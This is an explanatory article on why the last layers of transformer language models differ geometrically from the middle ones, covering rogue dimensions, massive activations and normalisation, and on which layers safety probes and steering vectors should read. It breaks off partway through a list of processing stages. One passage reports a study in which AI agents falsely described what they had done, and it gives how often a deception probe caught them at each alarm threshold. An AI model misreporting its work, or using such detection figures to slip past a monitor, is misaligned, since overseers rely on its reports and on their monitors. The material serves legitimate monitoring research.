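# Why the last layers of a language model differ from the middle ones, and which layers to monitor and steer

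## How a language model's layers lead to its output

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and the model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can handle. The model computes the probabilities through a few dozen layers, each of which revises a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token. These vectors hold information that may not appear in the finished text, such as that an answer is false, so safety researchers read them to catch bad behaviour and alter them to change what the model does. The vectors in the last few layers differ from those in the middle, so researchers have to choose which layer to read or alter.

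### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer begins by looking up each token in an embedding table, which holds one learned vector per vocabulary entry. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a typical large recent model, V4-Pro, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, vectors of 7,168 numbers and 61 layers. Much of the research uses smaller models, such as the one in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. To compare models of different sizes, researchers use relative depth, a layer's position as a percentage of the number of layers. Layer 30 is at 49% in V4-Pro and at 94% in the 32-layer model.

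Each layer, also called a block, has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network (or MLP) then works on each token separately. Both add their result to the vector that was already there. In the notation of Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, the update is

h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)

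where h_l is the vector at one token as it enters block l, and F_l(h_l) is what the block adds. (The formula hides the fact that F_l also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens.) If h_0 is the embedding and the model has L blocks, the vector that comes out at the end, h_L, is the embedding plus everything that the L blocks added.

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing and layers affect one another only through it. Information that one block adds stays there until a later block adds its negative. The paper also reports that the embedding and the output matrix mostly use a fairly small share of the available dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass information to one another. A vector can therefore hold a good deal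 of information that has little to do with the next token.

### From the last vector to a probability

Before a block uses a vector, a normalisation step brings it to a standard size. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called the gain, and adds a learned bias. Model builders have since mostly moved to RMSNorm, as *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) notes. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it as a cheaper version without the mean subtraction:

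RMSNorm(x)_i = g_i · x_i / RMS(x), where RMS(x) is the square root of the average of the squared coordinates

If the gains are 1, normalisation divides the vector (3, 4) by its RMS, 3.54, to give (0.85, 1.13). The vector (30, 40) gives the same result, because normalisation discards overall length and keeps direction. This will matter for steering.

One more normalisation follows the final block, and then comes the unembedding, a matrix W_U with one row per vocabulary token. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole output step as

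p = softmax(W_U · Norm(h_L))

A token's score, called its logit, is the dot product of the token's row and the normalised vector. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into the", and the only candidates are "cup", "mug" and "sink", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%.

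*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that, because the unembedding is linear, each logit is a sum of contributions if we treat the divisor in the normalisation as a constant. One contribution comes from the embedding and one from every attention head and feed-forward network. Researchers can also apply the final normalisation and unembedding to an earlier layer's output, a method called the logit lens. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues adds a learned correction for each layer.

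"Last layer" means the output of the final block, h_L. Some researchers take it before the final normalisation and some after. The two versions differ in direction as well as length, because the normalisation's learned gains stretch some coordinates and shrink others. A result about "the last layer" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

### Which parts of the network read a vector

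A part of the network reads a vector when it takes that vector as input. For example, every later block at the position of the word "tea" reads the vector formed there halfway up the stack, because the sum carries it upward. The vector also reaches later tokens through attention. Each attention head uses it to compute a key, which determines how strongly later tokens attend to "tea", and a value, which is the content they receive. Attention runs only backwards in the text, so "the" at the end of the phrase can draw on "tea", but not the reverse.

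Earlier layers can affect the output only through the residual stream. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved that in the standard design, the vectors of all tokens at any one layer fully determine the next-token probabilities. As a check, they deleted the keys and values that a running model normally stores, recomputed them from the residual stream, and had six small models generate 30 tokens each. Every token matched the models' normal output. The proof applies to the vectors of *all* tokens together, so a single token's vector at a middle layer may lack information that a later block will copy from an earlier token.

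Unlike the outputs of earlier blocks, the final block's output, h_L, goes only through the final normalisation to the unembedding. No attention follows, so the computations at other tokens cannot use it. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again from that token's embedding. Anything in h_L that did not affect the logits has no further effect.

During training, a model adjusts its weights to reduce its error at predicting each next token. Because attention connects tokens, the error at a later token also shapes the computation at earlier ones. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tested how much this matters by training models in which each position learned only from its own prediction. On an artificial task that rewards preparing numbers in advance, this restriction raised the error in one setting from 0.016 to 0.97,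 close to the 1.26 that a model scores by always answering zero. On ordinary text, it made a model the size of GPT-2 (a small model from 2019) only slightly worse, but the effect grew with scale and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. Vectors in the middle layers therefore serve later tokens as well as the next one, at least in larger models. The final block's output serves only the next token, because attention at later positions cannot read it.

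During training, some recent models pass their output vector to another module as well as to the unembedding. DeepSeek's models have an extra module for multi-token prediction, which combines the main model's output vector with the embedding of the next token and predicts the token after that, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Operators can drop the module when the model is in use, but the main model's weights have adapted to it during training. *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that the GLM, MiMo, LongCat and Qwen3-Next models use the same design.

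DeepSeek-V4 departs further from the standard design by carrying four residual streams in parallel and mixing them at every layer, so "the vector at layer 30" is really four vectors. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) observe in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not apply directly to models with several. They trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams. In its middle layers the streams fell into two groups, and by the final layer the differences between them had largely disappeared. This was only one small model, and layer-by-layer findings from single-stream models may not hold unchanged for V4.

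### Probes, steering vectors and error rates

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads one layer's vectors. The usual method is logistic regression, which Tillman and Mossing (2025) treat as the baseline in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. One collects labelled examples, say passages with and without violence, runs them through the model and saves the vectors h at a chosen layer. One then fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that w · h + b is high for the violent passages and low for the others. A monitor is any system that watches a model in use and flags unsafe behaviour. A probe is one of the kinds that needs the least computation, because the model has already computed h and the probe adds only one dot product per token.

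An even simpler way to find a direction is to subtract the average vector of the negative examples from the average vector of the positive examples. If violent passages average (2, 1) and harmless ones average (0, 1), the difference-of-means direction is (2, 0). The second coordinate is zero because its average is the same in both groups.

A steering vector v is a direction added to the residual stream while the model runs, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. For example, to make the model write more formally, one could subtract the average vector over casual replies from the average over formal ones and add the difference at some layer. The right strength depends on how long the vectors at that layer are. Adding (1, 0) to (3, 4) moves the first coordinate after RMSNorm from 0.85 to 1.00, but adding it to (30, 40) moves that coordinate only from 0.85 to 0.87. The choice of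 layer also matters, because an addition in the middle passes through all the remaining blocks and reaches later tokens by attention, whereas an addition after the final block can only shift the logits for the next token.

Researchers mostly score probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing yields 0.5, and 0.9 means the probe ranks nine out of ten such pairs correctly. In use, however, a monitor needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that score above this threshold. At a rate of 1%, a million harmless messages produce 10,000 false alarms.

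A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most of the cases it should detect. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents report honestly on everyday tasks such as returning a purchase or clearing out a mailbox. The researchers replayed transcripts of Google's Gemini models through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a probe on the smaller model's layer-27 vectors to detect false claims about what the agent had done. The probe's AUROC was 0.979 on 37 deceptive and 295 honest transcripts.

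| False-positive rate, per harmless turn | Share of deceptive transcripts caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

The 18.9% figure is seven of 37 positive transcripts, so these shares are rough. The false-positive rate is also more lenient than it looks, because it counts single turns and the benchmark's transcripts average 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest transcripts of that length. Zhang and colleagues report results only for layer 27, so we don't know whether another layer would have detected more.

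### The choice of layer

A probe takes little compute to run, but building one requires labelled examples and storage for the vectors it trains on. Even with a single stream, all 61 layers of a model as wide as V4-Pro produce about 437,000 numbers per token. Each additional detector adds false alarms, and each additional steering site adds a strength to tune. In practice, a team can read or change the model at only a few places, so it has to choose which ones.

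In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect deception in language models and found that accuracy was near chance in the early layers, peaked in the middle, and declined slightly towards the end. The pattern was different for the image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), the paper that introduced the method. There, the classes became steadily easier to separate all the way to the last layer. Those probes looked for the same classes that the output had to name, whereas a language model's output does not have to name deception.

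Researchers hold four views on which layers to monitor and steer. Some choose the middle layers because they think a model represents a text's meaning most clearly there, before the last layers shift to picking the next token. Others think almost any layer works after proper rescaling, because the last layers differ mainly in anisotropy (vectors that all point in similar directions) and rogue dimensions (a few coordinates with unusually large values). A third group prefers the last layers because they are closest to the model's output. A fourth group reads several layers at once, reasoning that different concepts are clearest at different depths and that nobody knows in advance which depth a new case will need.

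## How the geometry of the last layers differs

Arguments about which layer to use often start from the geometry of the vectors, meaning their directions, their lengths and the sizes of single coordinates. Researchers have measured this geometry layer by layer since 2019, and in many models the last layers look unusual. But the pattern varies with the model and the measure more than people often assume, and the middle layers have unusual features too.

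### Average cosine similarity

The usual way to compare the directions of two vectors u and v is their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The anisotropy of layer l is the average over random pairs of tokens:

A_l = average of cos(h_l(x), h_l(y)) over random pairs of tokens x and y

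Here h_l(x) is the vector for token x at layer l. If vectors pointed evenly in all directions, A_l would be about 0. A high value means that even unrelated tokens, such as "tea" in one text and "parliament" in another, have vectors that point in similar directions.

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) made the first such layer-by-layer measurement, on three models. GPT-2 is a decoder, which predicts the next token from the earlier ones, as today's chatbots do. BERT is an encoder, which reads a text in both directions and learns by filling in hidden words. ELMo is an older kind of network. In GPT-2's 12 layers, anisotropy was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then climbed steeply to almost 1 in the last layer, where any two tokens, however unrelated, had nearly the same direction. In BERT, by contrast, the next-to-last layer was much more anisotropic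 than the last.

Ethayarajh also compared vectors of the same word in different sentences, subtracting the similarity between random words. By this measure, the vectors became less alike in deeper layers. In GPT-2's last layer, the vectors for two uses of "dog" were hardly more similar than those for two random words. Taken alone, this result would imply that the last layer's vectors no longer identify the word being processed.

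### A few coordinates cause most of it

The cosine between two vectors u and v is a sum over coordinates, and coordinate i contributes u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). Averaging this contribution over many pairs and dividing by the layer's anisotropy, A_l, gives the coordinate's share of the anisotropy.

A made-up example shows how much one coordinate can contribute to the cosine similarity. Suppose each vector has 768 coordinates, of which 767 are random with mean 0 and variance 1, and one is always 100. For two unrelated tokens, the products of the random coordinates average 0, so the dot product averages 100² = 10,000. The squared length of each vector is about 10,000 + 767 = 10,767, so the expected cosine is 10,000 / 10,767, or about 0.93. If we delete the fixed coordinate, it falls to about 0.

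In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) showed that real models resemble this example. They studied four models, each with 12 layers and 768 coordinates: GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and XLNet, which learns to predict words in shuffled orders. They ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia through each and computed the cosines of 500,000 token pairs at every layer.

| Model | Anisotropy, layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Largest coordinate's share, layer 12 |
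|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.549 | 0.461 | 0.640 | 0.885 | 76% |
| BERT | 0.283 | 0.326 | 0.506 | 0.370 | 69% |
| RoBERTa | 0.666 | 0.690 | 0.696 | 0.745 | 66% |
| XLNet | 0.169 | 0.826 | 0.981 | 0.884 | 97% |

In GPT-2's last layer, one coordinate accounted for 76% of the anisotropy and two more accounted for another 21%. In XLNet's layers 10 and 11, a single coordinate accounted for at least 99%. The top coordinate in XLNet's last layer had an average value of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates rogue dimensions. After they removed the five largest contributors, anisotropy was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. In all layers, two uses of the same word were then clearly more similar than two random words, so the last layer still encoded word identity.

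Only GPT-2 changes sharply at the very end. RoBERTa is highly anisotropic from layer 2 onwards, XLNet's anisotropy starts rising in the middle layers, and BERT's falls in the last layer.

An average cosine can also hide the effect of a large coordinate. Suppose the large coordinate in the example is +100 for half of the tokens and −100 for the rest. Half of the pairs then have a cosine near 0.93 and the other half near −0.93, so the average is about 0. But each pair's cosine still depends almost entirely on whether the two tokens have the same sign in that coordinate.

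To detect this effect, Timkey and van Schijndel computed the cosines of the same token pairs with and without the top coordinate, and squared the correlation between the two sets. This r² is the share of the variation in cosine similarity that the other 767 coordinates can explain. It was 0.028 for XLNet's layer 12 and 0.046 for BERT's layer 11, so which tokens counted as similar depended almost entirely on one coordinate. For GPT-2's layer 12 it was 0.82. GPT-2's top coordinate mostly raises all cosines together, like the fixed 100, and has less influence on how the pairs rank.

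### Standardisation

A simple correction is to standardise each coordinate, using its mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i over a large sample of tokens:

z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

In the example with +100 and −100, subtracting the mean changes nothing because the mean is 0. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the values into +1 and −1, so the coordinate has no more weight than the others.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested the correction against human ratings of how similar or related two words are, using four datasets with 4,577 word pairs in all. They gave each word one vector by averaging its vectors from 200 to 500 sentences. Standardisation brought the models' cosines closer to the human ratings in every layer except BERT's early ones. Agreement had been poor in the last layers, but after standardisation the later layers matched the ratings as well as the middle layers did, or better.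 Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates vary so much that they still dominate the cosine.

This is good evidence that the last layers of these models keep the meanings of words. It's weaker evidence about what a safety monitor is meant to detect. Averaging over hundreds of sentences removes the context, and whether a statement is deceptive depends on context. The test also used cosine similarity, which weights each coordinate by its size, whereas a trained probe learns its own weights. Standardising coordinates one at a time leaves the correlations between them unchanged, and these differ from layer to layer.

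### Whether the model uses the rogue dimensions

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether models use their rogue dimensions, since unused ones could be safely deleted. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity had very little influence on the predictions. In BERT's last layer, the mismatch between a coordinate's contribution to cosine similarity and its influence on the predictions was smaller.

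The largest values in a model's output vector can have little effect on its predictions. Coordinate i of the normalised output vector adds x_i · W_{t,i} to the logit of token t, where W_{t,i} is the matching entry in the unembedding. If that entry is nearly the same for all tokens, the coordinate changes every logit by nearly the same amount, and the softmax cancels out the shared change. For example, logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0.

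*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of disabling outlier dimensions in every layer at once. In RoBERTa, this meant setting 48 parameters to zero, which raised the model's prediction error from 1.99 to 7.85. Disabling 48 random parameters left the error at 2.00. This is compatible with the previous result because the effect depends on depth. Disabling the outliers only in BERT's last layer barely affected the model, and the damage grew as more of the layers below were included. So in these models, later blocks depend on the large values, but the final prediction mostly does not.

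Newer decoders behave differently. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the last layers of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 50,000 passages from Wikipedia. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median value across passages was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers among several thousand coordinates. They then set all the outliers to zero and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly.

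| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |

Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. The outliers therefore strongly affect the output in six of the eight models. The other two, Gemma and OPT, resemble GPT-2 in the earlier test.

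In most of the models, the outliers push predictions towards common tokens. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outliers, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for about 31% of the passages and "a" for another 10%. In the full model, its 36 outliers contributed about as much to the logits of such words as the other 5,084 coordinates combined. Favoring common words is a sensible default, because "the" and "a" alone made up 7.5% of the correct answers. When the context calls for a rarer word, the other coordinates can outweigh the outliers. Most of these last-layer outliers were not outliers in earlier layers, which suggests that they serve the output step specifically. This is some of the clearest evidence that the last layers of modern decoders have a function that the middle layers lack.

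Rogue dimensions can also carry information about a task. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight small models on five yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They then discarded every coordinate except the one with the highest variance and classified examples by applying a single threshold to it. Average accuracy fell from 81.9% to 79.7% for GPT-2 and from 83.6% to 69.4% for BERT. Fine-tuning had optimised the vectors for these tasks, so the result does not show that a model that has not been fine-tuned keeps such information in one coordinate. But it is a reason to rescale rogue dimensions before fitting a probe rather than delete them.

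### Why rogue dimensions arise

One explanation is word frequency. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* that the size of BERT's outlier values tracks how often a token occurs in the training data. These values occur in two coordinates. One was most strongly linked to frequency in layers 4 to 6, where disabling it also did the most harm. The other was most strongly linked to frequency in the early layers, but disabling it hurt word prediction most in layers near the end of the model.

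Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in a protein model or an audio model, which fits the frequency explanation, since both have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 units. But they did find outliers in an image model, where disabling two coordinates lowered accuracy on a 100-class task from 92.5% to 84.9%. An image model has no word vocabulary, so word frequency cannot be the whole explanation.

In their results, BERT predicted common words more often without its outliers, whereas most of the decoders Macocco and colleagues studied predicted them less often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the difference between encoders and decoders, or between the two definitions of an outlier, may explain this.

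More recently, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found a frequency effect in the embedding table as well. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, they measured how far each token's embedding moved between training checkpoints, excluding only the opening phase of training. In two decoder families, Pythia and SmolLM2, the embeddings of frequent tokens moved much less than those of rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5 between frequency and movement. The effect was weak or absent in EuroBERT, an encoder whose builders balanced the training data across languages.

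The training loss offers a possible mechanism. In 2019 Gao and colleagues described how training can squeeze token embeddings into a narrow cone, a problem they called representation degeneration, as Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) recount in *The Shape of Learning*. We can see why from the arithmetic of a training step. When the correct answer is some other token, basic gradient descent changes the unembedding row of token t by

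−η · p_t · h

where η is the learning rate, p_t is the probability that the model gave to t, and h is the normalised output vector. A rare token is almost never the correct answer, so nearly every step pushes its row away from the current h. If the vectors h have a common average direction, the rows of all rare tokens drift the opposite way together. Many models use the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding, and in those the drift also affects the vectors that enter the first layer.

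Godey, Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, doubt that this is the main cause. They found anisotropy in language models whose training objectives should not produce the drift, and in transformers trained on other kinds of data. They suspect the attention mechanism itself, but acknowledge that they found correlations and did not identify causes. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, responded with a counterexample. The large Pythia models are ordinary transformers, yet their vectors are spread evenly around the origin.

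Kovaleva and colleagues traced the large outlier values in BERT to the normalisation that ends each block. Both the learned gain and the learned bias were more than three standard deviations from average at the same few coordinates in at least half of the layers. When the team trained a smaller BERT from scratch, these parameters began to diverge after about 50,000 steps, roughly when the model's error began to fall. This explains how the values become large but not why training favours large values.

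The large values sit in single coordinates rather than in directions that mix many of them, even though little in a transformer's design singles out a coordinate, apart from the normalisation's parameters. One could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust every matrix to match and get the same outputs. But Adam, the usual training algorithm, does depend on the choice of coordinates, because it divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradients. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah argued in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023) that Adam is the most likely reason the large values line up with single coordinates.

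These explanations could all be partly right. Skewed word frequencies could create a shared direction, Adam could align it with a coordinate, and the normalisation's gains could enlarge it. No experiment described here tests all three steps together.

### Decoders with a peak in the middle

Razzhigaev and colleagues reported almost the opposite of the GPT-2 pattern. In the decoders they measured, including GPT-2, Llama 2, OPT and Falcon, anisotropy was highest in the middle layers and lower in the early and late layers. In encoders it was fairly even across layers.

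The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the measures differ. Razzhigaev and colleagues first subtract the average vector. They then find the direction in which the vectors vary most and report its share of the total variance:

anisotropy = σ_1² / (σ_1² + σ_2² + … + σ_k²)

where the σ's are the singular values of the centred data, from largest to smallest. The two made-up examples with a large coordinate show how far the measures can diverge.

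| Large coordinate | Average cosine | Share of variance in the top direction |
|---|---|---|
| Always 100 | 0.93 | below 0.01 |
| +100 or −100, equally often | about 0 | 0.93 |

A coordinate with a large constant value raises the average cosine but disappears when we subtract the mean. A coordinate with a large variance can lower the average cosine but remains after we subtract the mean. Calling a layer "anisotropic" therefore means little unless we specify the measure. For example, the last layer of GPT-2 can have the highest average cosine while a middle layer has the highest share of variance in one direction.

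### Massive activations

The peak in the middle may come from a few very large values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a value that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size in its layer. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers, the largest was around 2,600 and the median was 0.2. Such values appeared in only two of the 4,096 coordinates, and only at the first token of a text and at the first full stop or line break. They arose suddenly in layer 2, stayed almost constant until layer 30 and then shrank.

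Unlike a rogue dimension in the last layer, a massive activation affects very few tokens. Sun and colleagues found no overlap in LLaMA2-7B or LLaMA2-13B between the coordinates with massive activations and those with large values at many tokens. Macocco and colleagues found no massive activations in the last layers of the eight models they studied.

Even one such value can dominate a measurement of variance. A sample of 4,096 tokens at one layer of LLaMA2-7B contains 16.8 million values. If all of them had size 0.6, which is larger than about 90% of them, their squares would add up to about 6 million. The square of a single value of 2,600 is 6.8 million. If Razzhigaev and colleagues' samples included tokens with such values, those values would produce a peak in the middle layers and a fall at the end.

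Massive activations are essential to the model. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69% to 37%, and the model could no longer predict text. When they replaced the same values with their averages over many texts, performance didn't change. So the values are necessary, but they carry almost no information about the particular text. Their main effect is to draw most attention, from the next layer on, to the tokens that hold them.

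Later studies broadly confirm this life cycle. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that massive activations in LLaMA, GPT-2 and Qwen models first appear in an early feed-forward network, and that the residual stream then carries them through the middle layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that once they emerge, the affected token's vector keeps nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers, whatever the input. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that in Phi-2 and OPT the values build up over many layers instead of appearing suddenly.

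Normalisation seems to play a part here too. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that the first token's vector in GPT-2 models suddenly becomes much longer at particular layers (layer 2 in the smallest model) and shrinks back to near its original length in the final layers. This growth did not occur in versions of the models without LayerNorm.

In the middle layers, these tokens can distort the average vector that a probe reads over a text. Suppose the first token has a value of 2,500 in one coordinate and the other tokens have values near zero there. The average is then about 50 for a text of 50 tokens and 25 for a text of 100. Both averages are more than 100 times the typical size, and they differ only because the texts differ in length. Leaving out the first token solves most of the problem in models like LLaMA2-13B, where only that token is affected. In Mistral-7B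 and LLaMA2-70B, massive activations also occur at punctuation marks and at words such as "and" or "of".

### Vectors grow longer with depth

Residual-stream vectors also change in length from layer to layer. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, measured their length in a range of models. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, length grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which compounds to a factor of almost five (1.045³⁶). In the smallest GPT-2 model, it grew faster than exponentially. The first token was an exception, as one would expect from its massive activations, and in some EleutherAI models the vectors became shorter at some depths.

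Heimersheim and Turner favour the explanation that residual stream vectors grow with depth because of normalisation. Normalisation removes the vector's original length from a block's input, so the block cannot easily write the exact negative needed to erase old information. It can more easily write new information at a larger size, which makes the old information count for less after the next normalisation. Consistent with this, they found that the attention weights that write to the residual stream grow with depth at about the same rate as the vectors. They present the explanation as a guess, and it does not fit well with the models whose vectors shrink.

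The growth in length of residual-stream vectors doesn't affect their cosine similarity, so it is separate from anisotropy. The growth does matter for any method that adds a vector of fixed length. In GPT2-XL, a steering vector that is 10% as long as the residual-stream vector at layer 5 is only about 2% as long as the one at layer 41. Comparing layers at the same absolute steering strength therefore puts the later ones at a disadvantage, even if the layers are otherwise alike.

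### Before or after the final normalisation

Many published figures for "the last layer" include the effect of the final normalisation. The Hugging Face transformers library, which researchers commonly use to run open models, can return a list of the vectors at every layer. In its code for GPT-2 and Llama, the earlier entries are the plain outputs of the blocks, but the last entry is the final block's output after the final normalisation. The final block's plain output, h_L, is missing from the list.

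Ethayarajh took GPT-2 from a version of this library, and so did Timkey and van Schijndel. The jump in GPT-2's anisotropy from 0.640 at layer 11 to 0.885 at layer 12 may therefore combine the effects of the last block and the normalisation. BERT and XLNet do not have this problem, because each of their blocks ends with a normalisation.

The normalisation can change anisotropy in either direction. In the earlier example, where one coordinate of every vector is fixed at 100, a final RMSNorm with a gain of 0.01 for that coordinate and 1 for all others makes it no larger than the rest, and the average cosine falls from 0.93 to about 0.001. A large gain on an ordinary coordinate with a non-zero mean would increase anisotropy. Machina and Mercer found that the final LayerNorm of the large Pythia models changes during training so that the vectors become more evenly spread. Macocco and colleagues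 found signs that large gains and biases in the final normalisation help to produce the outliers in the models they studied, which include Pythia-12B. Vectors that are evenly spread on one measure may therefore still have extreme coordinates on another.

One can check which version a program returns by multiplying the last vector directly by the unembedding and comparing the result with the model's logits. If they match, the vector already includes the final normalisation. To get h_L itself, one has to record the final block's output while the model runs.

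## The case for reading the middle layers

The main argument for the middle layers starts from which parts of the network read each vector. Later blocks and later tokens read a middle-layer vector, whereas only the unembedding reads the final block's output. Predicting the rest of a text takes general information about it, such as its topic, who is speaking and whether the tone is hostile, so a model predicts better if its middle-layer vectors hold such information. In the final vector, training gives the model no reason to keep anything that doesn't help with the next token. If this is right, a probe for a general property such as deception should work best in the middle layers and worse at the end. (The same reasoning applies to steering.)

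### How much of the argument researchers have tested

A transformer's design determines which vectors later tokens can read, but we need experiments to measure how much they depend on this access. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized models on ordinary text in three ways and compared their average prediction errors.

| Training | Error (cross-entropy) |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Each position learns only from its own prediction | 3.40 |
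| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the error by 2.05, and the reduction is only 0.12 smaller when no position learns to prepare information for later ones. So in a small model, later tokens mostly use information that already helped an earlier position predict its own next token. Wu and colleagues call this information breadcrumbs. The argument still holds in a weaker form, because middle-layer vectors do contain information that later tokens need, but at least in small models, training to help later predictions explains little of it.

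Later tokens depend less on the upper layers of earlier tokens than on the lower ones. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) replaced the vectors of earlier tokens with random ones at a chosen layer. This often did little harm in the final 30% to 50% of layers, but lower down it could reduce performance to chance. They also asked for the capital of Italy and swapped in the vector for "France" from another prompt. The model still answered "Rome" when the swap was in the top third of its layers, but answered "Paris" when the swap was lower down. Later tokens have apparently received the information they use from earlier ones by somewhere between half and two thirds of the way up the model. If vectors become less general once later tokens stop using them, that change should begin well before the last layer.

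Later blocks also seem to use vectors from the upper half less. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that skipping a block in that half affects the blocks above it and the output much less than skipping one lower down. Blocks in the first half mostly write vectors that point against the current one, which partly erases it. Blocks from near the middle onwards mostly strengthen the current vector, and this switch comes at a similar relative depth in models of different sizes. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* likewise concludes that blocks in the second half do not build on earlier intermediate results. These findings fit the idea that a model has done most of its general processing by the middle. They also suggest that the later blocks need less general information than the argument assumes.

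The remaining step, that the last layers lose whatever the next token does not need, is an inference. Information stays in the residual stream until some block writes its negative, and a model may not learn to do that just because the information is no longer needed. Wu and colleagues' artificial task provides a small counterexample. Their two-layer model received a random number x at each position and learned to compute sin(10x), which only later positions needed. A linear probe could still find this value in the model's final vector, although the current output did not depend on it and later positions could not read it there. This shows that the last layer can keep information that nothing after it uses, though a two-layer model is weak evidence about what survives 30 or 60 layers.

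### Stages of inference

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) took four GPT-2 and four Pythia models and, one layer at a time, either deleted the layer or swapped it with its neighbour. The models still made 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. Most of the damage came from changes to the early and final layers. Deleting a middle layer did little damage, and swapping it with its neighbour did even less, which suggests that neighbouring middle layers read and write vectors in much the same format.

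Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined every model. Swapping the last layer with the one before it was about as harmful in some models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. In a separate deletion test, Belrose and colleagues found that only the first layer was crucial, and that removing any other barely raised the error. So models can sometimes do without the last layer, even where its vectors look unusual.

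Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements on up to 16 models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They propose that a model works in four stages:

1. **Detokenization.** Early layers join neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention in these layers goes mostly to nearby tokens.
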